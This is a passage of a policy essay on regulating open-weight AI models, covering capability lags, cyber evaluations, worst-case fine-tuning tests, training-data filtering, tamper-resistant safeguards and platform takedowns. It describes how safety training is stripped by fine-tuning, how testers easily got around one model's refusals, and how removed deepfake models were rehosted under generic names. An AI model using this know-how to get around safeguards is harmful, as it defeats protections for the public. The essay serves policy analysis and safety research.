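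This affects how to write a floor. A rule against removing safeguards binds D but doesn't affect a publisher that never added any. If the floor prohibits only removal, B might even benefit from leaving refusals out, because there would be no safeguard for anyone to remove unlawfully.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so it matters much more that no one can recall them than it would if they were ten years behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap equals 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's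 closed Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technical beginner could do to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

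In the second kind of test, a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, so progress in them overstates what a model could do against a well-protected company.

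Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but they easily got around this. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models tested, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which performed less well.

CAISI reached similar results in its own assessment of GLM-5.2, which it finished on 8 July. It judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier.

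It is less certain whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap narrowed. But in October 2026 Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months, using Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened again. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. These tests also don't measure other dangers, such as biological weapons.

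### What a lag of months means for a floor

Suppose a law allows A to offer a dangerous new ability only to customers it has vetted. If B is four to seven months behind and the law does not cover B, the restriction on A only delays D, who can download the same ability four to seven months later.

That time has some value. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with the strongest closed models can find and repair weaknesses. But the window is short compared with how long institutions take to act. Congress has had the FRONTIER Act for more than four months without a final vote. Repairs can also reach users too late. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before they reached users. It did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

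The lag also shows that a compute threshold is a poor way to track an ability as it spreads. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, at 148.2 and xAI's closed Grok 4, from July 2025, at 147.4. It estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 86 times less. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and the scores are too close to say which model is better. If the estimates are roughly right, though, Grok 4 was well above the American threshold of 10²⁶, while Kimi K2.5 matched it on this index about six months later and was below even the European threshold of 10²⁵.

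A rule about a dangerous ability therefore has to cover everyone who might publish a model with that ability, because the protection ends once a single developer outside the rule can build and publish one. This need for full coverage is a better argument for minimum obligations than fairness between competitors, but it is also a demanding standard.

Z.ai has begun to delay its own releases. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest models for hacking. The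 two weeks added little to a lag of several months, and once Z.ai released the weights, it had no more control over the copies than any other publisher.

Z.ai went further with GLM-5.4, which it announced on 23 November. It offered the model by subscription and said it would publish the weights after completing its safety measures, Mynavi News reported in *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). A day later it had given no date, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Xataka suspects a commercial motive, since people who cannot download the model have to pay for it. Until Z.ai publishes the weights, it has all of A's powers over GLM-5.4 and could obey any order in the table above. Xataka adds that Chinese researchers have proposed making safety work of this kind a norm for all open models before release.

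### The case for leaving weights open

Defenders of open weights often reply that closed models are insecure too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened the safety training of both an open-weight Llama 2 model and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. They altered the closed model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that limiting the publication of weights leaves the more basic weakness in place.

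The experiment shows that hosted models need watching as well as open-weight ones. But Toh and Jain make a good argument against the conclusion drawn from it. A company hosting a model can detect such an attack and revoke the attacker's access. It may miss some attacks, but each one it finds gives it a chance to fix the weakness for every user, which the developer of an open-weight model does not have.

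A rival can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, without stealing the weights. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this claim, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If it is true, closed developers cannot keep their lead just by guarding their weights, which is a reason to expect short lags. But it gives B no reason to think publication is harmless, because a theft would only put A in the position B is already in.

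The benefits of open weights are easier to establish. C can keep its patients' notes on its own computers, and B cannot withdraw or change the model C depends on. Xataka reports that the financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers. Gomes stresses the benefit to countries that cannot train large models, and cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. For many other countries, adapting somebody else's weights is the most realistic way to have a model under local control.

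Outsiders can also inspect an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, and AISI relies on access to weights for some of its research. But inspection works less well for weights than for ordinary software. An expert can often find the faulty line by reading a program's code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. If a researcher finds a fault, B can correct it only in the next version.

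### Does restriction move the risk elsewhere?

Gomes mainly argues that restricting open weights without a supervised alternative may reduce what regulators can see more than it reduces the risk. Users would turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and publishers outside Western rules.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These findings concern chip controls and workplace rules, and neither measures how many people would switch if fewer developers published weights, or what they would switch to. Also, a person who runs a private copy is already out of a regulator's sight, so restriction can't make that person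 much harder to see.

Gomes is more convincing about the limits of one country acting alone. If a country stops its own developers from publishing models, its citizens can still download them from elsewhere, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Domestic firms like B would lose their business, while D would have almost the same choice of models. This supports wide coverage, which a floor is supposed to provide, at least as much as it supports leaving weights open.

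Gomes would rather build the rules into chips. New AI chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set amount of computation, while older chips would stay outside the system for years. This does not solve the fine-tuning problem Gomes describes. C's fine-tuning run would take only twelve and a half hours on one chip at the speed assumed earlier, and D's could be shorter. If the threshold were low enough to cover D's work, the chips would also record many student projects.

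### Added risk, and what to compare it with

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. Criminals already have search engines, older open-weight models and ways around the safeguards of closed ones, so releasing B's model makes people less safe only if it adds to the risk from those tools. Suppose 1,000 people attempt some kind of attack each year, 20 succeed with existing tools, and 25 would succeed if they also had B's model. The release would be responsible for five successful attacks a year. Toh and Jain note that a US government report in 2024 found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor and respond as models improved.

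Some releases look less alarming by this test than by their benchmark scores. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved none of the long, multi-stage attack challenges, though it often completed the early stages. It would have been of little use to someone relying on it to run a whole attack unaided, but it might have helped a skilled attacker who could complete the later stages.

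But the comparison shifts with every release. Suppose ten publishers release models one after another, each raising the number of successful attacks by five. Each publisher can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, so none fails the test, but together they have raised the number from 20 to 70. With lags as short as four months, this could happen within a few years.

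A legislator could prevent this by fixing the point of comparison, for instance at the tools available on a certain date. But then the tenth publisher might have to withhold a model even though D could download an equally dangerous one from the ninth, so withholding it would protect almost nobody. A fixed comparison therefore works only if it also stops the earlier publishers, though a moving one is fairer to the tenth. Under either rule, B has to estimate the added risk before it publishes, because it cannot take the weights back if the estimate is wrong.

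## Can a safety duty be met before release?

An open-weight developer controls its model only until it publishes the weights, so its legal duties must be ones it can carry out before then. The law could require the developer to test what a hostile user could make the model do, leave dangerous material out of the training data, build in safeguards that are hard to remove, or release the model in stages. Researchers and developers have tried all of these, with much better results against biological misuse than against hacking.

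### Testing the model an attacker would make

Developers of open-weight models often test safety by measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures the released version, which a determined attacker will alter before using. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on one of their biology tests because it refused to answer. After they trained it to stop refusing and to perform better at biology, it scored above their human expert baseline of about 20%.

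In worst-case testing, the developer attacks its own model before release. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained a nearly finished gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to nearly zero while it kept its general ability. They also trained it to do as well as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it practiced on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

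OpenAI researchers compared the altered gpt-oss models with three open-weight rivals and with the company's closed model o3, which it had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model with "High" capability gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. On four internal biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

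The hacking results were weaker. Training on the puzzles raised the score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a simulated network attack without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

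According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. Before it published the weights, OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

The study probably underestimates what a capable attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues had little specialised training data, used simple tools, and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. Most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. Small differences in score mean little. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy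 for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below o3 on the kind of biology question where Wallace and colleagues' altered version scored a point above o3. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision itself.

The conclusion also goes out of date quickly, as AISI's hacking results for GLM-5.2 less than a year later suggest. A developer would have to repeat the work for each new model.

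Few developers seem to have tested their models under hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten popular families of open-weight models from 2025, including Z.ai's GLM-4.5, and found such tests only for gpt-oss, though they stress that developers may have run tests without reporting them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, treats this testing as a necessary step before release. It recommends the tests rather than reporting a study like OpenAI's, but Z.ai publishes some of the strongest open-weight models.

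A duty to test achieves little unless the law also specifies what a developer must do after a bad result. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model because even maliciously altered versions of it would pose an acceptable risk. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one. They would also set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot intervene after release.

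But the choice of zone depends on a "holistic judgment" about where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society can absorb. That may suit a careful company, but a regulator would struggle to prove that B had judged wrongly.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also make a model less dangerous by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. By the earlier formula, training each one took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is below every compute threshold discussed so far. They trained one model on all the data, and for the others they removed text about biology that could be used for medicine or weapons.

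Their fullest filter works in two stages. A program finds documents containing at least two terms from a list that includes words such as "pathogen", and a small AI model then judges whether each document is really about the unwanted topic. More than 90% of documents never reached the second stage, so the filter used less than 1% as much computation as training. For B, 1% of a $7.5 million run would be $75,000, plus the staff to build and check the filter.

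On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions related to biological threats, with no noticeable loss of general knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of related biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training safeguards but left the filtered models unchanged. Filtering would therefore help C, which might otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

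Filtering the training data lasts longer than refusal training, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where further training can expose it again. If someone removes the refusals from a well-filtered model, it still lacks the knowledge needed to answer, and they would have to train it on the missing biology.

The filtered models could still use information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer before each one, and the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of the topic helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note that a person who can easily find the right document may not need much help from the model. Filtering also seems to do little to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which don't depend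 on specific facts.

The resistance is modest when measured in money. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, or about $70 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker who got that far could cheaply continue. They place more hope in the difficulty of collecting good training data, since a relatively harmless research collection and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and one skilled group could collect the data and share the resulting model with everyone else.

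In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, and found that filtering works better as models grow. In their largest models, it made training about 7,000 times less efficient at producing medical ability.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how quickly a model can relearn filtered material. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. With active suppression, in which the training software regularly adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the removed documents, it needed 2.09 million tokens. That is about 20 times as many, but still far fewer than the 100 million used in C's fine-tuning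 run on medical notes.

These figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested models on particular facts. Its models were also larger. Still, 300 million tokens is not a measure of how strong filtering is in general.

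How well filtering works also depends on how the developer does it. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that its biology scores were about level with those of o4-mini, a similar model whose data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. A law that merely required developers to "filter dangerous material" would treat this effort the same as filtering that clearly worked. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart because developers disclose so little. For six of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues checked, developers mentioned some safety-related selection of data, in two cases in no more than three sentences. A duty based on the finished model's knowledge would be harder to satisfy with ineffective filtering, but someone would have to test the model.

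### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Dangerous work in biology depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of training documents. A filter can remove those documents, along with many harmless ones, and a model trained on the rest will still be able to write letters and computer programs. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8% to 10% of documents.

Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. A programmer who repairs a security flaw must understand how someone could exploit it, and a model that reads enough normal code learns how programs fail. B could remove articles about attacks, but the model might work out much of their content from the remaining data. If B also removed the code, the model would lose one of its main uses. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work.

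OpenAI's results suggest that it may be difficult to keep hacking ability out of a model by filtering its training data. Training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles added little, and most of the model's failures came from weaknesses in long computer tasks of any kind. If hacking ability rises mainly with general competence, there is no separate set of dangerous documents to remove. The evidence covers only one model from 2025, but it is a reason to doubt that a filtering duty would do much about cyber abilities, where open-weight models have come very close to closed ones.

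Dangerous knowledge can't be perfectly separated from useful knowledge in biology either. A filter aimed at dangerous viruses will also remove material that vaccine researchers want. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the host of a closed model could give trusted users a separate database of the missing knowledge. A developer that releases open weights can't restrict the database to trusted users in this way, because it has no way to check who is using a downloaded copy.

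### Safeguards that survive alteration

Many researchers have tried to build safeguards into a model's weights so that fine-tuning cannot remove them. The inventors of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of hostile training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same methods, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

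One recent proposal, *Gradient Immunity* (2026), protects a small, safety-critical part of the model, for example by freezing or encrypting it, and leaves the rest open to fine-tuning. *Gradient Immunity* assumes that the attacker does not delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the ground that doing so takes much more effort than ordinary fine-tuning. That assumption fits C, which does not want to remove the protection. It is much less safe for D, who has a complete copy and unlimited time, and who needs only one person to succeed and share the result.

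Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so methods that resist fine-tuning can only make removing them harder. Even resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps might add only minutes and tens of dollars to an attack. They are unsure whether anyone can build in enough resistance to matter. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure resistance, and variously use tokens, training steps, computing cost or human effort. Most tests cover only fine-tuning, although people also compress models and merge them with others. A safeguard that survives one of these changes can fail under another.

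No developer could honestly promise a safeguard that nobody can remove. Legislators could require safeguards to withstand a stated amount of fine-tuning, but with today's methods that amount would have to be low. Developers might also build superficial safeguards that pass the official test but resist little other tampering.

The same problem affects the new EU ban on systems that make intimate images without consent. If courts decide that B must guard against cheap fine-tuning, B cannot rely on any of these safeguards to "reliably prevent" such images. Keeping sexual images out of the training data might work better. But O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on text, and Casper and colleagues found that only two of the image and video generators they checked reported selecting data for safety reasons.

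### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release a model in stages, first letting a few testers use it, then offering it as a service, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in roughly this way. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, present the release as an example of good practice, so the account is the company's own.

B would learn only a limited amount during the hosted stage. Most customers of a service use the model as it is, so their behaviour reveals little about what people will do with altered copies. B could offer fine-tuning as part of the service and watch what customers try, but someone with bad intentions who knows the weights will be released can wait for them.

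Some intermediate options would leave B with partial control, but only because they stop short of a fully open release. B could let approved users download the weights, but one of them might pass on a copy. It could also keep part of the model on its own servers, so that a user's copy would not work without B's cooperation. Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part of a large model, and that constant communication with the server slows the model down. B could instead encrypt the whole model in a form that still runs, but the available methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, and B's model has at least 30 billion. B could also tie the model to special hardware, which many small users could not afford.

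### What A, B, C and D could do

| Duty | A and B | C | D | Effect on later derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | Affordable, but requires specialists | Too expensive on OpenAI's scale | Has no reason to do it | Estimates their dangers without limiting them |
| Filtering training data | Cheap if planned before training | Possible only for its own fine-tuning data | Can refrain from adding dangerous data | Knowledge stays missing until someone supplies it |
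| Safeguards that resist removal | Can add them, but not reliably | Can try to preserve B's | Sets out to remove them | Weaken with further training |
| Staged release | A never reaches the last stage; B needs servers and staff | Can start with one clinic | Uploads once | Delays them |

Worst-case testing at OpenAI's assumed budget would cost B at least 13% as much as its $7.5 million training run. C spent about $25 on fine-tuning, and the same testing budget is 40,000 times that amount. A closed developer such as A needs the test less, unless it lets customers fine-tune its model or someone steals the weights.

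Requiring every developer to test would create a security risk as well as a financial cost. To find out how dangerous a model could become, a tester has to create the dangerous version. OpenAI kept its altered models to itself and presumably had the security to do so. If the law required every small developer to do the same testing, there would be many more such models, on badly protected computers.

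C cannot filter B's original training data either, because that training is over. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, this kind of work takes large amounts of computing power and data, and access to the training process. C and D can control only what they add, so their equivalent duty is the prohibition on training a model with dangerous material. This complements B's duty, because later training can fill gaps in a model's knowledge.

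A much smaller test would suit C. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers who change a model retest the parts that the change affects. C could give the model the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and check whether it answered more of them afterward. This could catch the accidental loss of a safeguard, which is the mistake C is most likely to make, but it would not show what an attacker could do. C would need B, or a public body, to supply the requests and define a bad result.

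## Where can rules be enforced after release?

When D uploads an altered copy of B's model under a pseudonym, a regulator doesn't know whom to order to comply. But the model often passes through businesses the regulator can identify before anyone is harmed. A hosting platform stores the file. A company may run it for customers who lack the hardware, using chips rented from a cloud provider, and a payment firm may handle the money. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon also has to buy materials from a supplier. A legislator could give each of these businesses duties that would be pointless to impose on D.

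### Hosting platforms

A hosting platform can remove a model, close the uploader's account, ask people to identify themselves before they download, and reject files that match ones it has already removed. The uploader can move to another platform or send the file to people directly, so these measures work mainly by making the model harder to find.

The law requires platforms to do little of this. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give people a way to report illegal content, and a platform that ignores a well-founded report can lose its protection from liability. But governments may not make platforms monitor everything their users upload. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over users' uploads, though not from federal criminal charges. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule covers intimate images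 but not the models that make them.

Platforms mostly enforce their own policies. Hugging Face bans models designed to break into computers or write malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed, roughly 0.2% of its public models. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Another altered version by the same uploader stayed up, and the company did not answer questions about why it treated the two differently.

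One possible reason is that a missing safeguard does not prove a criminal purpose. A security firm testing its own network might also want a model that never refuses. But uploaders can easily evade a policy based on purpose by giving the model a harmless-sounding name.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Models that make sexual images of real people are a good test of what removal can achieve, because one large platform deleted tens of thousands of them after a single policy change. Most are LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a general image model to draw a particular person, character or style.

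Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024, an average of about 430 times each. The researchers also sorted models from two popular families by hand and found 2,083 that imitated an identifiable person, 96% of which imitated women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making such a model could take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

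Some of these models may have had innocent uses, such as satire, and download counts don't measure how many images people made. But many of the models' descriptions hinted at sexual uses. At the time, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people from its pages, but not the models that could produce them.

In May 2025 Civitai banned the models as well, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reports that Civitai's payment processor suspended service around the same time anyway.

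Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to two University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from the site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of users organised to save the models, and that by July 2025 more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face under generic names. Searching Hugging Face for a person's name would not find them, but the organisers had built a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new copy.

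Hugging Face's policy did not clearly cover these files. 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly banned models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues pointed to a clause against content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which most of these models probably breached. That July, journalists sent Hugging Face the addresses of some sexual deepfake models, and the company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Almost a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found more such tools on the platform. Most of the users from its earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, though Hugging Face no longer hosted some or all of their uploads.

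Nvidia, the chip company, announced in September 2026 that it would buy the AI model platform Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date and reports that the US Justice Department is examining the deal. Officials have asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". This competition concern also applies to safety rules, because the more a regulator relies on one platform to remove dangerous models, the more power that platform's owner has over everyone else's models.

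### What the removals achieved

The ban probably reduced the number of public copies. The 5,000 models that turned up on Hugging Face were about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted, though other copies may be on private computers or smaller sites.

For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight platforms for image models that openly advertised a use that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts, from sexual content to copyright infringement. They found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. Only 935 of these imitated real people, far fewer than the Oxford researchers had counted on Civitai alone. The two counts are consistent with a large fall in the number of openly advertised models of this kind, but they don't measure one, because Wang and colleagues searched by keyword and would have missed models with disguised names.

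Removal did much less to stop people who knew where else to find the models. One of the eight sites is an archive that publishes no content policy and links to copies stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found 997 models there that Civitai had already banned, about 12% of the archive's models in their collection. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. Of the models in the collection that the archive added that month, about 79% came from Civitai on 24 April.

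The archive linked to copies in 942 Hugging Face repositories, which only 424 accounts had uploaded. Hugging Face could therefore remove many files by acting against a few hundred accounts. But it relies heavily on user reports, and about 80% of those repositories had a missing or empty description, so a visitor would hardly know what to report. Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share lists of the models they remove to help each other find copies.

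Nobody has measured how many casual users gave up. Some probably did, because people now have to know about an archive, whereas a search on Civitai used to be enough. But demand for such images did not obviously fall. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three forums after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act in spring 2025 and, within a week, a major deepfake site closed because a service provider had cut it off.

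The researchers compared deepfake activity on each forum with an estimate of what would have happened without these events. They based the estimate on activity involving other kinds of pornography on the same forum, weighted to match the earlier trend in deepfakes. Activity rose above the estimate on all three forums, although on one it began rising before the events. They found no evidence that the forums were taking anything down, so the study tests the threat of enforcement more than enforcement itself. If image generators were improving at the same time, deepfakes might have grown faster than other pornography even without these events.

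The Civitai ban seems to have left fewer public copies and probably fewer casual users, but a determined user could still get the files. Having fewer casual users would help if much of the abuse comes from people who act on impulse, such as a teenager with a grudge against a classmate. It would matter much less for a biological weapon, because one determined user is enough to cause the harm.

### Payment firms

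Payment firms have no general duty to check what AI models their customers distribute, but card networks have their own rules, such as Mastercard's rule against "illegal or brand-damaging transactions". A legislator could require payment firms to stop serving a platform that repeatedly ignores removal orders. This can work on a business like Civitai, which needs payment firms to sell its internal currency to users.

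Payment pressure works less well on the uploaders, few of whom seem to be motivated by money. Hawkins and colleagues put the total tips for all 34,439 "Celebrity" models at roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. Some makers earn more. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models to one apparent commercial operation, which displayed 914 completed commissions. But sellers can direct buyers to another website, and Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after its payment processor left, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note.

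Cutting off payment also comes too late for models that already exist. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of the paid requests users post on Civitai were for a LoRA rather than finished images. The buyer and anyone who receives a copy can keep making images with that file without paying again. Biometric Update reported that such requests were still visible on the site in early 2026.

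Payment firms can also cut off lawful businesses without any decision by a court or regulator, which is a good reason not to rely on them too much. In 2025, processors cited Mastercard's rule when they demanded that the online shop Steam remove a number of sexual games, although Mastercard said it allowed all lawful purchases. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has since warned Mastercard, Visa, PayPal and Stripe against denying people service over their political or religious views. A payment firm could defend cutting off a service more easily if it acted on a published order against a named platform than if it had to guess which models a government disliked.

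### Companies that run models for others

A company that runs an open-weight model for customers has the same powers over its own copy as A has over a closed model. If it offers an image generator in Europe, the new EU bans on intimate imagery already give it a reason to use those powers.

Some of these companies have acted only after outsiders complained. OctoML, which once generated images for Civitai's users on Amazon's servers, added a filter after journalists reported that people were using the service to make sexual images of real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. More recently, Wang and colleagues checked two companies that sell access to image models and found that one offered 3,928 of the models in the researchers' collection.

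Hugging Face also lets people try models on its own cloud service, through a feature called Spaces, without downloading them. In July 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools there, and seven produced a fake nude in response to a simple request. The researchers found lax safeguards around intimate imagery, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator (Loupia 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

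Hugging Face has a much weaker excuse for not policing tools that run on its own service than for not policing files that people download. It can require a filter on a hosted tool or switch the tool off for every user at once. A determined user would then have to run a private copy, which takes some knowledge and, for the largest models, a lot of hardware.

### How much hardware a private copy needs

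A computer must have enough memory to hold the model's weights while it runs:

memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

All the parameters count here, because the computer may need any of them for the next token. The earlier estimate of training compute used only the active ones. Developers often publish weights at two bytes per parameter. Users can compress them to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

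| Model | Two bytes | One byte | Half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 2 trillion parameters | 4,000 GB | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB |

The small model fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory if each parameter is stored in half a byte, and no company has a record of its use there.

The large model needs 13 data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each at half a byte per parameter, or 25 at one byte, plus some extra memory for the text it is processing. Few people own such equipment, but anyone with a payment card may be able to rent it. At $2 per chip-hour, 25 chips cost $50 an hour. The cloud provider then has records of the customer's account, payment and times of use.

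This difference will not last for any given level of ability, because newer chips hold more memory and small models keep improving. A user can also keep part of a large model on disk and load it piece by piece, which is very slow but might be acceptable to someone who needs only a few answers. B's model may already be able to run without a cloud provider. If it has 30 billion parameters in total, it takes up 15 GB at half a byte per parameter, which fits on a good home computer.

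### Customer checks by cloud providers

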